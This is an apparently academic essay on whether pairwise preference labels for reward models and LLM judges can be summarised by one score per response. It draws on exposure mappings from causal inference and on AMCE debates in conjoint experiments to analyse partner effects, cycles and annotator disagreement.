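Xu and colleagues ranked chatbots by their win rate against a baseline, and the ranking changed when Llama-3-70B or Claude-3-Opus served as the baseline. If one score per chatbot were enough, the ranking would be the same for every baseline. However, the researchers found no outright cycles between chatbots after averaging over instructions and both presentation orders.

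Averaging over prompts can reverse a ranking without any partner effect at the level of responses, so this result does not establish one. Suppose a steady chatbot scores 0 on every prompt, while an uneven one scores 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest. Against a weak baseline that always scores −3, the steady chatbot wins 95 per cent of the time and the uneven one 86 per cent. Against a strong baseline that always scores 3, the steady chatbot wins 5 per cent and the uneven one 14 per cent. The ranking reverses even though the labels on each prompt are perfectly separable. The cycles that Xu and colleagues counted within single instructions are better evidence of a partner effect, because they involve no averaging over prompts.

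### Judging responses alone and side by side

Another way to look for the partner's influence is to have responses rated alone. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. They then checked whether the higher-rated response also won the comparison. People's ratings and comparisons agreed on only 41 per cent of 500 pairs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreed on 42 per cent of 42,000 pairs.

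Those figures overstate the conflict, because in about three-quarters of the human mismatches one method gave "equal" and the other gave a winner. When both gave a winner, the winners differed 34 per cent of the time. That is still high, but people comparing the same pair also disagree often. A fourth annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 63 per cent of the time, even with half credit when only one of the two was "equal".

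Annotators' explanations suggest that they weigh qualities differently when comparing two responses than when rating one alone. In one case, annotators comparing a pair preferred the denser response and found the other dull, while those rating the denser response alone marked it down for its density. But density doesn't always count for more in pairs. Bansal and colleagues also describe annotators who rated dense responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing pairs.

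Tripathi and colleagues tested the same difference by editing responses. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and recorded which answer each of four machine judges preferred. They then asked another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing the facts. The rewrites reversed about 35 per cent of pairwise verdicts, but when the judges scored each answer separately, they reversed the order of the scores only 9 per cent of the time.

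In a second experiment, both responses followed all the formatting instructions that the judges had to check. Judges who scored the responses separately gave both the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of pairs, but judges who compared them directly called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent. Seeing two responses together apparently leads judges to find a difference and act on it, even when told to ignore that kind of difference.

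However, a high flip rate is compatible with one score per response. A fixed bonus for assertive phrasing leaves the labels separable, as does the bias towards familiar formats discussed earlier. Adding a bonus of 1 in log-odds to the losing response would reverse every pair in which it trailed by less than 1. The gap between 35 and 9 per cent shows that comparing and rating produce different scores, or that a seven-point scale is too coarse to register small advantages. To find a partner effect, Tripathi and colleagues would have needed to test the same edit against several partners and compare the changes in log-odds.

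People's labels also shift with what the interface draws to their attention. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked participants to compare a vehicle's short routes through a simulated environment. The researchers tried to change how participants compared the routes without changing what the participants valued. Displaying each route's total reward, or how far it fell short of the best possible decisions, moved choices towards the displayed quantity. Training participants to use one of these criteria also moved their choices towards it. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. The experiment shows that a label depends on which differences the annotator notices as well as on the annotator's values, though it used routes rather than texts and didn't vary the partner either.

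### Contrast, salience and attention

Three mechanisms could connect the partner to the verdict. The simplest is contrast, where a response looks better beside a poor partner and worse beside a good one. Suppose A's perceived value is r(A) + c[r(A) − r(B)] and B's is r(B) + c[r(B) − r(A)]. The perceived gap is then

(1 + 2c)[r(A) − r(B)].

This kind of contrast multiplies the gap between any two scores by 1 + 2c, so multiplying all the scores by that factor accounts for it completely. It creates a partner effect only if its strength varies from pair to pair.

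Salience is more disruptive because the pair determines which features count. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles in human preferences to cases where different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose A, B and C have accuracy scores of 3, 2 and 1 and style scores of 1, 2 and 3. An annotator who always goes by accuracy when it differs by at least 2, and by style otherwise, will produce a cycle without any randomness, choosing B over A, C over B and A over C.

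The third mechanism is limited attention. Xing writes the log-odds for a pair as

log-odds = default + attention × value difference.

The value difference is the difference the annotator would perceive after considering everything relevant. Attention is a multiplier of zero or more that measures how much this difference affects the label. The default covers influences unrelated to value, such as position or a familiar format.

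Xing motivates the formula with rational inattention, an economic model in which a person weighs the benefit of choosing well against the cost of gathering information. At the best trade-off, the multiplier equals 1 divided by this cost, so differences that are hard to check have little influence on the choice. Xing assumes the same form holds for preference labels in general.

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the labels are separable, because multiplying each value by the attention level gives valid scores. Suppose A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0, and attention is always 0.5. The log-odds are 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C, so the first two sum to the third. Now suppose the difference between A and C is hard to spot, and attention for that pair is 0.2. Its log-odds fall to 0.4, and the sum around the cycle is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6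 instead of 0.

If annotators pay more attention to errors that are easier to detect, that would explain why they notice a wrong date only when the other response gives the right one. An even split of votes would then be ambiguous. The two responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few annotators noticed.

Xing's reanalysis of a perceptual experiment provides some evidence that attention varies. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference, so Xing could estimate how strongly each person's choices responded to it, as a multiplier that ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose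 it.

But these multipliers vary between people. If each person has a single multiplier that applies to every pair, nobody has a partner effect. The sixfold range therefore supports the main rival explanation at least as well as it supports pair-by-pair attention.

### Annotators with different tastes

Suppose half the annotators give A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random. The pooled labels are not separable, even though each group's labels are.

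| Pair | First group | Indifferent group | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| B over C | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| A over C | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% | 1.05 |

If the pooled labels were separable, the log-odds of A over C would be 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60. They are 1.05, so the sum around the cycle is 0.55 rather than zero. The indifferent half keeps every pooled win rate below 75 per cent, or 1.10 in log-odds, which compresses the largest gap most. An analyst who saw only the pooled labels would conclude that A's advantage over B falls from 0.80 when the other response is a copy of B to 0.25 when it is C, although no annotator behaves this way.

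An attention model fits the same labels exactly. If everyone scores A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, attention of 0.40 for each neighbouring pair and 0.26 for A against C gives log-odds of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. Xing proves more generally that, for any proposed values, some combination of attention and defaults reproduces the observed win rates, so collecting more labels of the same kind cannot help distinguish between these values.

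Mixed tastes can even make the majority preferences cyclic, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. Suppose there are three equal groups. The first gives A, B and C the scores 2, 0 and −2, the second gives those scores to B, C and A, and the third gives them to C, A and B. With some noise in their choices, the pooled groups prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 59 per cent of the time.

Such differences in taste exist in real data. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of orderings to human votes on the runaway-car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. A second, with 26 per cent, favoured doctors and executives at the expense of those groups, and a third had the remaining 15 per cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the curation of a large preference dataset, also lists conflicting groups of annotators as a common source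 of cycles, along with near ties and subjective tasks that have several defensible answers.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a single language model can also contain several orderings and use a different one each time it answers. In most cases, their mixture predicted the verdicts on held-out pairs at least as well as one Bradley-Terry ordering. But a mixture can't be the whole explanation. For OLMo 3 7B on the isotopes, the fitted mixture reduced to a single ordering, yet the model fell short of the transitivity condition by almost 8 points more than a single noisy ordering predicts. Gemma 4 31B shows a smaller discrepancy of the same kind on the moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise correlated across items could look like a mixture.

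### What would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be to have each annotator judge all three pairs. A Bradley-Terry annotator is equally likely to produce a cycle and its reverse, so the two should be equally common in a group of such annotators, however much their tastes differ. In the example where half the annotators are indifferent, each cycle would occur in 7 per cent of annotators. If instead everyone had the pooled log-odds of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05 because of limited attention, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would occur in 12 per cent of annotators and the reverse in 7 per cent. A study with about 550 annotators, each giving three labels, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

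This test needs annotator identities and a fixed prompt, and it assumes that people don't adjust later answers to match earlier ones. It fits with *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, which reports that researchers cannot identify the mix of annotator types from unlinked pairwise labels and need rankings of three or more responses.

Even without annotator identities, win rates can rule out a mixture of annotators with different tastes in extreme cases. Any fixed ranking of A, B and C satisfies at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". For a Bradley-Terry annotator, the three corresponding win rates sum to less than 2, and the same is true of the average over any group of such annotators. If each of the three win rates is above two-thirds, their sum exceeds 2, so mixed tastes cannot explain the cycle. This check also suits machine judges, because a model that switches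 between orderings may use a different one for each comparison, and its three verdicts then need not fit a single ranking.

A developer could test attention directly by randomly giving some annotators more time or a list of the factual errors in each response. If hidden differences cause the departures, this help should change the log-odds most for pairs whose differences are hard to see, and the sums around cycles should move towards zero. Recording response times could also help the developer distinguish a true near tie from a large difference that annotators missed. In the experiment with tilted bars, the choice alone revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

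## How can a partner be summarised by a few features?

If a prompt has 101 responses, each response has 100 possible partners and may have a different chance of winning against each one. A reward-model dataset typically contains one label per response, so to estimate these chances a researcher has to treat some partners as equivalent, for example all the long ones. Statisticians call the rule for grouping partners an exposure mapping, and the group a partner falls into is the response's exposure. They developed the idea for studying vaccines and social networks. In preference data, one response's win is the other's loss, which makes many reasonable-looking mappings wrong.

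### Where exposure mappings come from

Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, traces the idea to a 1995 paper by Halloran and Struchiner. In 2008 Hudgens and Halloran developed it for people in separate groups, using two assumptions. The first, partial interference, is that treatment affects only people in the same group, much like the first assumption in the dormitory study. The second, stratified interference, is that only the proportion of treated people in the group matters, so it makes no difference which neighbours were vaccinated. An effect can then compare a person's outcomes in a group where 75 per cent are vaccinated with their outcomes in a group where 25 per cent are.

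Manski (2013), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, describes a range of such assumptions. The strongest is that people respond only to their own treatment, and the weakest allows them to respond to everyone's treatments in any way. Interactions within a reference group and anonymous interactions, where the number of treated people matters but their identities do not, fall in between.

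The general definition comes from Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*. An exposure mapping f takes the full list of treatments z and the traits θᵢ of unit i, such as a list of that person's friends, and returns an exposure. The mapping is correctly specified if, for every unit and any two assignments z and z′,

f(z, θᵢ) = f(z′, θᵢ) implies yᵢ(z) = yᵢ(z′),

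where yᵢ(z) is the potential outcome of unit i. In words, equal exposures imply equal potential outcomes.

*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives a mapping with four exposures that would suit an anti-bullying programme in schools. It records whether a student takes part and whether at least one of their friends does. For a student with five friends, there are 64 ways to assign the programme to the six of them, and the mapping reduces these to four. Counting the participating friends instead would leave 12. If the programme's effects also spread through friends of friends, both mappings are wrong, because two assignments with the same exposure can then lead to different behaviour.

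For preference labels, let p(A, C) be the share of annotators who would choose A over C, and let h(A, C) be A's exposure when its partner is C. The mapping h is correctly specified if

h(A, C) = h(A, D) implies p(A, C) = p(A, D).

This is weaker than the original definition, which would require each annotator to give A the same label against C as against D.

### From no information to the full text

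The table lists mappings for a response A with 100 possible partners, starting with the coarsest.

| Summary of the partner | Example | Outcomes per response | What must be true of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | They choose A equally often against every partner |
| Type | Which of three models wrote it | 3 | They choose A equally often against everything one model wrote |
| Features | Three lengths, headings or none, right or wrong | 12 | Nothing else about the partner affects how often they choose A |
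| Relative features | Longer, shorter or the same length; more assertive than A or not | Up to 6 | Only these contrasts affect how often they choose A |
| Identity | The exact text | 100 | No restriction |

The coarsest mapping ignores the partner, and it fails for almost any labels. Suppose response A wins with probability a whichever response it is compared with, and B and C likewise win with probabilities b and c. One response must win each comparison, so a + b = 1, a + c = 1 and b + c = 1. The only solution is a = b = c = 1/2, so the mapping is correct only if both responses are equally likely to win in every comparison.

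A mapping that records only which model wrote the partner can be correct for every response only if all the responses from one model are interchangeable. Suppose one model wrote both A and B, and C is any other response. If the mapping is correct for C, then C must win equally often against A and against B. Since C's losses are their wins, A and B must also win equally often against C. Similarly, if the mapping uses length, headings and correctness, any two responses that share these features must do equally well against every other response. This restriction doesn't apply to roommates, because one student's grades don't determine the other's.

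A researcher can relax this by separating the responses under study from a pool of partners and applying the mapping only to the responses under study, which may then differ from each other in any way. AlpacaEval makes a similar separation when it compares every chatbot with a fixed baseline. Partners with the same exposure must still be equally hard for a given response to beat, which is a strong assumption if the exposure is only the name of the model that wrote them.

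The Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of unknowns differently, by assuming a formula for the outcomes. In *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026) separate three kinds of assumption: whose treatments matter, how to summarise those treatments, and what formula the outcomes follow. The first two kinds treat some potential outcomes as the same. The third, which they call an outcome model, keeps potential outcomes distinct but restricts their values. For example, if 101 responses all have different Bradley-Terry scores, response A has a different win probability against each of the other 100, but the scores determine all of these probabilities.

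Karwa and colleagues also show that, for a treatment z that is either 0 or 1 and an exposure e, any set of potential outcomes can be written as

Y(z, e) = own part(z) + partner part(e) + z × interaction(e).

When the outcome is the log-odds of a win, z could be 1 if the response has headings and 0 if it doesn't, and e could be the partner's identity. If we set the interaction to zero for one reference partner, the interaction for any other partner is the partner effect of changing from the reference to that partner. If the labels are separable, the interaction is zero everywhere, however many exposures there are. So a researcher can keep every partner distinct and still have separable labels, or use a very coarse mapping and have non-separable labels.

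### Features that belong to the pair

Relative features such as "longer than A" break two conditions that researchers often rely on, though they are tempting because annotators see the two responses side by side. *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (Huber, Kueck and Mattes, 2026) states both conditions: a unit's exposure must depend only on the other units and their connections to it, not on its own treatment, and every combination of own treatment and exposure must have a probability above zero.

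Suppose responses have 100, 200 or 300 words and are otherwise alike. Annotators prefer longer responses, and each extra 100 words adds one point to a response's Bradley-Terry score. The table gives response A's exposure and its chance of winning.

| A's length | Short partner | Medium partner | Long partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Same length, 50% | Partner longer, 27% | Partner longer, 12% |
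| Medium | Partner shorter, 73% | Same length, 50% | Partner longer, 27% |
| Long | Partner shorter, 88% | Partner shorter, 73% | Same length, 50% |

Editing A's length moves us up or down a column. If a short A is paired with a medium partner and we lengthen A to medium, its chance of winning rises from 27 to 50 per cent, but its exposure also changes from "partner longer" to "same length". To keep the exposure fixed, we would have to replace the partner too.

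Defining the exposure by the partner's length relative to A's can give very misleading answers. With the exposure fixed at "same length", A wins 50 per cent of the time at every length, so length appears to have no effect. With the exposure fixed at "partner longer", and medium and long partners equally common, a short A wins 19.4 per cent of the time and a medium A wins 26.9 per cent. The difference is only 7.5 percentage points because the short A meets medium and long partners, while the medium A meets only long ones. Against any single partner, lengthening A from short to medium adds between 15 and 23 points.

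For a long A, the effect at "partner longer" does not exist, because no partner is longer. If the three partner lengths are equally common, the chance of meeting a longer partner is two-thirds for a short response, one-third for a medium one and zero for a long one. When some units cannot receive an exposure, Aronow and Samii restrict the analysis to those that can. Here that would exclude the long responses, which a developer worried about rewarding length would most want to study.

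The feature "near-duplicate of A" has the same problem. Once we correct an error in A, its partner may no longer be a near-duplicate, and we would be answering a different question if we made the same correction in both.

The simplest fix is to treat A's length as the treatment and the partner's own length as the exposure. All nine combinations can then occur, editing A doesn't change the exposure, and the two lengths together still show which response is longer.

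Relative length also fails to describe these labels completely, since a short A wins 27 per cent of comparisons against one class of longer partner and 12 per cent against the other. If relative length were a complete description, a short response would do equally well against medium and long partners, and a long response would do equally well against short and medium ones. The longer response would then win the same share of comparisons in all three pairs. If that share were 70 per cent, or 0.85 in log-odds, the sum around the cycle of long over medium, medium over short and short over long would be 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85 rather than zero. Labels that relative length describes perfectly therefore fail the cycle test, unless length has no effect.

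### Naming an effect and describing the world

Sävje separates two uses of exposure mappings. Researchers can use a mapping to specify which part of a complicated situation they are asking about, or to claim that nothing the mapping leaves out affects the outcome. In Sävje's example, researchers studying whether a vaccine prevents transmission at home can define an exposure by who in the household is vaccinated. This defines the household effect without claiming that infections never pass between households.

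A developer can likewise ask how A does against long partners compared with short ones, without believing that length is all annotators notice. Sävje defines the outcome at an exposure as the expected outcome over all the assignments that produce it. Suppose A wins 30 per cent of the time against long accurate partners and 70 per cent against long inaccurate ones. A's expected outcome against a long partner is 50 per cent if the two kinds are equally common, and 40 per cent if three-quarters of the long partners are accurate. The answer therefore depends on the design, as the sleep plan's overall win rate does. A's chance of winning against long partners would be the same whatever the mix only if the mapping were correctly specified.

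Studies of roommates have used different summaries for different questions. Li and colleagues cite a Dartmouth College study that described roommates by an academic index and a Harvard study that described them by whether they smoked. We can define an interesting effect with either summary, even if neither fully describes a roommate's influence.

Most of the literature after Aronow and Samii uses one mapping both to name exposures and to make a claim about the causal structure, because this lets researchers treat exposures like ordinary treatments. Sävje thinks researchers rarely know enough about that structure to justify the claim. Using the mapping only to name exposures avoids this unlikely claim, but the resulting comparisons need careful interpretation because they can even have the opposite sign to the underlying effects. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure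 Contrasts* (2024) seeks conditions that rule out this sign reversal.

### Choosing from theory or from data

Aronow and Samii leave researchers to choose the mapping using their knowledge of the subject. For preference labels, the experiments with rewritten answers and the annotators' own explanations suggest candidate features, including density, assertiveness and accuracy. The chosen mapping may omit a feature that affects the label. In the wrong-date example, A did much worse against the partner with the right date than against the ordinary one. If both partners were the same length, a mapping based on length would treat them as identical, but one based on whether the partner gives the right date would distinguish them.

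Karwa and colleagues point out that if researchers allow for interference from more units than necessary, their assumption remains true, whereas leaving out a unit that matters can make it false. The same holds for features of a partner, so a mapping that is too fine is safer in this respect than one that is too coarse. But every additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of exposures, and with one label per response, there are soon too few labels for each exposure. At the extreme, where every assignment is its own exposure, Aronow and Samii see no meaningful way to estimate average effects of particular exposures.

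The alternative is to learn the mapping. Huber and colleagues train a neural network to predict outcomes from people's treatments, traits and social ties, and use the values in one of its intermediate layers as the learned exposure. They then use this exposure to test whether a simpler mapping captures all the interference. If it does, the learned exposure should be unrelated to the outcome once the simpler exposure is known.

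A developer could adapt this test by checking whether a numerical representation of the partner's text helps predict A's wins after accounting for the partner's length. If it does, length leaves out something predictive about the partner, though the test would not show what. The representation should be computed from the partner alone, because a network that also takes A as input could learn a relative feature, and editing A would then change the exposure.

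An exposure mapping can predict well and still be wrong. *Causal Inference under Interference with Learned Exposure Mappings* (2026) studies how pollution travels from sources to people. Researchers cannot observe the air's movement directly, so they infer it from measured concentrations. Several models of that movement can fit the data equally well but support different conclusions about spillover. Preference data could easily have the same problem. If nearly all the long partners in a dataset are also accurate, a mapping based on length and one based on accuracy will predict A's wins about equally well, but they will give different predictions for what would happen if a developer padded an inaccurate partner.

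Gao, Harshaw and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models*, prove that for every test of an exposure mapping against a more permissive one, the worst-case rates of false alarms and missed violations add up to at least one. Rejecting at random, without looking at the data, does equally well by this measure. So a test that wrongly rejects a correct mapping at most 5 per cent of the time will miss some large violation at least 95 per cent of the time, however many units the experiment has.

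If each annotator compares A with only one partner, the data may not show whether the partner affects individual labels. Suppose half the annotators would choose A over either C or D, and the other half would never choose it. The partner then makes no difference to anyone's label. Now suppose instead that half would choose A over C but not over D, and the other half would do the reverse. Changing the partner would then change everyone's label. In both cases, A wins half its comparisons against each partner, so the data look the same.

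The weaker definition based on win rates avoids this problem, since A's win rate is the same against C and D in both cases. A developer with many annotators on each pair can compare the two rates directly. But with one label per pair, the same problem arises across responses, because some may do better against C than against D and others worse, and these differences can cancel out.

Gao and colleagues still see a use for tests for a specific departure that the researcher has reason to suspect. They construct a reliable test for the case where a person's outcome changes linearly with the share of treated neighbours, provided nobody has too many neighbours relative to the size of the experiment. A developer who groups all partners over 200 words as "long" could similarly test whether A's log-odds of winning fall steadily as partners within that group get longer.

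## Which effects of a single response are still well defined?

The effect of a single response is well defined once we specify its partner or the distribution its partners are drawn from. This holds no matter how far the labels depart from one score per response. Only the advantage of A over B with no partner specified, which is what people usually want from a reward model, requires separable labels.

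As before, p(A, C) is the share of annotators who would choose A over C. Suppose A and B are responses to the same prompt, and a developer can compare each of them with C or with D.

| | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 80% | 45% |
| B wins | 60% | 65% |
| A's advantage over B | +20 points | −20 points |

### One partner at a time

The simplest effect fixes the partner:

effect against C = p(A, C) − p(B, C).

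The effect of replacing B with A, with the other response held fixed, is how much more often annotators would choose A than B against that response. This effect is +20 points against C and −20 points against D. In log-odds, A's advantage over B is 0.98 against C and −0.82 against D, so the partner effect of changing from C to D is −1.8. Because the sign reverses, no model with one score per response can reproduce all four win rates.

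The definition assumes nothing about how annotators reach their choices. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, model voters who weight each attribute of a candidate according to what stands out in the pair. Editing one candidate can then change how a voter values the other, unchanged candidate. Similarly, if A has headings and B doesn't, replacing B with A might make annotators notice that C has none. The 20 points would then partly reflect a drop in C's appeal. They would still be the right answer for a developer who plans to show A beside C, but they would not measure A's merit in isolation.

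### Averaging over partners

Few developers care about one particular partner. The partner-averaged effect weights each partner by its probability under a distribution Q:

partner-averaged effect = Σ Q(C) × [p(A, C) − p(B, C)], summed over all partners C.

If C makes up a share q of the partners and D the rest, A's lead over B is 0.20q − 0.20(1 − q), or 0.4q − 0.2. A leads by 10 points when three-quarters of the partners are C, ties at one half, and trails by 10 points at one quarter. The claim "A is better than B" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the partner distribution Q. Two developers using different Q could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same two texts, even with the same annotators and unlimited data.

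A response's win rate under Q is its own average probability of winning:

win rate of A = Σ Q(C) × p(A, C).

In the example, A's win rate is 0.45 + 0.35q and B's is 0.65 − 0.05q. The difference between them is the partner-averaged effect only if both use the same Q. Suppose the dataset paired A with C 90 per cent of the time and B with D 90 per cent of the time. A would win 76.5 per cent of its comparisons and B 64.5 per cent. A would appear to be ahead by 12 points, even though the two responses tie when each is paired with C and D equally often.

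The effect within an exposure compares A and B only when the partner belongs to one group, such as long responses. It averages over the partners in that group, using their relative shares under Q. If C is short and D is long, the effect within "long" is −20 points. If both are long, it is again 0.4q − 0.2, where q is now C's share of the long partners. The effect therefore still depends on the shares chosen within the group, unless its partners are interchangeable. Li and colleagues assume that roommates with the same attributes are interchangeable, so they can define average peer effects from the students' potential outcomes without using the probabilities of different room assignments.

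### Changing the partners, or changing everything

A spillover effect holds the response fixed and changes its partner:

spillover effect on A = p(A, D) − p(A, C).

When the competing response changes from C to D, A's win rate falls by 35 points and B's rises by 5. A developer can use these spillover effects to see how far a response's win rate might move with a change of competitor. The two effects differ by 40 points, which is also how much A's advantage over B falls.

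The peer effects in the dormitory study have the same form, since they compare the grades a student would get with one set of roommates and with another. Li and colleagues use them to find the room assignment that would maximise students' performance. With preference labels, re-pairing a fixed set of responses can only redistribute wins, not add to them, because every comparison has exactly one winner.

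The same constraint applies to whole models. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, and a language model is a policy whose actions are its responses. Let V(π, Q) be the average probability that a response from policy π beats a partner from Q. Three comparisons between an old and a new policy answer different questions:

- V(new, Q) − V(old, Q) is the gain against a fixed set of partners.
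- V(new, old) − ½ is the new policy's lead when it competes directly with the old one.
- V(new, new) − V(old, old) is the change when both responses in every pair come from the updated policy.

The last one is always zero. If one policy writes both responses independently, each has the same chance of winning, so the policy's average win rate against itself is 50 per cent before and after the update, however much the policy improves. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the headings example, where adding headings to both responses changed nothing.

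Individual responses can still gain or lose when both the response and the mix of partners it is compared with change. For example, a developer might replace A with B while C's share of the partners falls from 80 to 20 per cent.

| | C is 80% of partners | C is 20% of partners |
|---|---|---|
| A's win rate | 73% | 52% |
| B's win rate | 61% | 64% |

When the developer replaces A with B and the partners also change, the recorded win rate falls from 73 to 64 per cent. With the new partners, A would have won only 52 per cent, so the replacement gained 12 points. With the old partners, it would have lost 12. The 9-point fall is a well-defined effect of changing both the response and its partners, but the developer can't use it to decide whether to keep B.

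### The same average in conjoint experiments

Political scientists have used a partner-averaged effect since 2014, when Hainmueller and colleagues proposed summarising each attribute in a conjoint experiment, such as their survey on presidential candidates, by its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. To find the AMCE of being rich rather than poor, we would:

1. Take a rich candidate and an opponent, and find the share of voters who would choose the rich candidate.
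2. Make the candidate poor, leave everything else about both candidates unchanged, and find the share again.
3. Subtract the second share from the first.
4. Repeat this for every combination of the candidate's other attributes and the opponent's attributes, and average the differences, weighting each combination by its probability.

In symbols,

AMCE = Σ P(s, C) × [p(rich with s, C) − p(poor with s, C)],

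where s stands for the candidate's other attributes, C is the opponent, and P(s, C) is the probability of that combination. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, counts three averages in this quantity: over the candidate's other attributes, over the opponent's attributes and over the respondents. The partner-averaged effect of a given response has only the second and third, because the rest of the text is fixed. A developer who asks whether headings help in general needs all three.

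Estimating the AMCE relies on the two assumptions described earlier, that neither other tasks nor position affects a choice. Researchers must also randomise the attributes and give every combination they want to study some chance of appearing. An experiment on immigration excluded doctors with less than two years of college, so Hainmueller and colleagues average an attribute's effect only over cases where both versions of the profile could exist. The effect of headings has a similar limit, because a one-word answer cannot sensibly have them.

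Averaging is as necessary in the immigration experiment as in the survey on presidential candidates. The experiment allowed more than two trillion pairs (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022, *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments*), but its 1,407 respondents judged only five each.

Conjoint researchers also report marginal means. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models as substitutes for human respondents, defines the marginal mean of an attribute level as the average probability of choosing a profile that has it. This is a win rate, and the AMCE is the difference between two marginal means.

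*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* defines each profile's mean potential outcome as an average over competing profiles. The formula for the average marginal component effect (AMCE) therefore includes only one profile, but the effect still depends on which competing profiles were in that average.

That dependence can change a study's conclusion. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reviewed articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88 per cent drew every attribute from a uniform distribution, which makes each level equally common. They reanalysed one such study, in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates. Under the uniform distribution, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 points. When de la Cuesta and colleagues averaged over the attributes of actual members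 of Congress instead, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. The uniform average had included many candidates unlike anyone in Congress. This reanalysis changed the candidates' own attributes along with their opponents', so it doesn't isolate the influence of the opponent.

### When the average and the majority disagree

The main dispute over the AMCE is about averaging over people. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) proved in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the AMCE can be positive for a feature that most respondents reject. Imai reproduces their example, in which five voters rank four candidates. Every voter compares each candidate with the other three, so a candidate can win at most 15 votes.

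| Candidate | Rank for three voters | Rank for two voters | Votes won, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male Republican | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Female Republican | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Male Democrat | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Female Democrat | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Three of the five voters prefer the man whenever the two candidates belong to the same party. Yet men win 14 of the 30 votes and women win 16, so the AMCE of being male is −2/30, or about −7 percentage points. The AMCE is negative because it depends on the strength of voters' preferences as well as their direction. Changing a candidate's gender moves the candidate by one rank for the three voters who prefer men but by two ranks for the other two voters, so it changes the result of more contests for those two.

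If the feature is headings instead of gender, three of five annotators might mildly prefer headings while the other two strongly dislike them. The partner-averaged effect could then be negative, and a developer who trained on it would remove a feature that most annotators like.

The AMCE's defenders, who include its three inventors, accept this arithmetic. They reply, in Imai's summary, that the AMCE measures an average difference in vote share, as originally interpreted, and that the women in the example do receive more votes. The two sides disagree only about which quantity is useful. The defenders' argument is convincing when options differ in many ways at once. For example, nearly all annotators might prefer curly quotation marks to straight ones in otherwise identical responses, but this preference would hardly ever decide a real comparison. Its average effect would be close to zero,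 so a developer choosing what to improve would be right to ignore it.

A developer might instead count the partners that a response beats with a majority of annotators. Imai mentions a similar quantity for elections, the probability that a candidate wins more than half the votes. By this measure, B does better than A because it beats both C and D, while A beats only C. But if three-quarters of the partners are C, A has the higher win rate, 71 per cent against 61. Specifying Q therefore doesn't settle which response is better if people disagree about whether to count votes or majority wins.

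Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, makes a different objection, that the AMCE mixes preferences with unrelated compositional effects. Suppose every annotator decides by format alone, preferring tables to lists and lists to plain prose, and splits evenly when the formats match. If the three formats are equally common among partners, changing a list to a table raises a response's win rate from 50 to 83 per cent. If 80 per cent of partners are prose and the rest are split evenly between tables and lists, the same change raises it from 85 to 95 per cent. The effect shrinks from 33 points to 10 although no annotator's preferences have changed. Ganter proposes another quantity, the average component preference, for researchers who want to describe preferences. For a developer who wants to know how often an edit will change the outcome, each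 figure is correct for its own mix of partners.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an applied study, reports AMCEs and marginal means and warns that neither is a majority preference. Preference datasets should carry the same warning, especially where the developer has pooled annotators with different tastes.

### Rankings computed from every pair

Win rates are one way to turn a table of pairwise probabilities into scores. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define a general class of such scores, which they call generalised average ranking scores:

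θ = E[F(μ(X))].

X is a prompt, μ(X) is the full table of pair probabilities for that prompt, and F is any fixed rule that turns the table into scores. The expectation averages these scores over prompts. Frauen and colleagues rank language models, but the same rules apply to several responses to one prompt.

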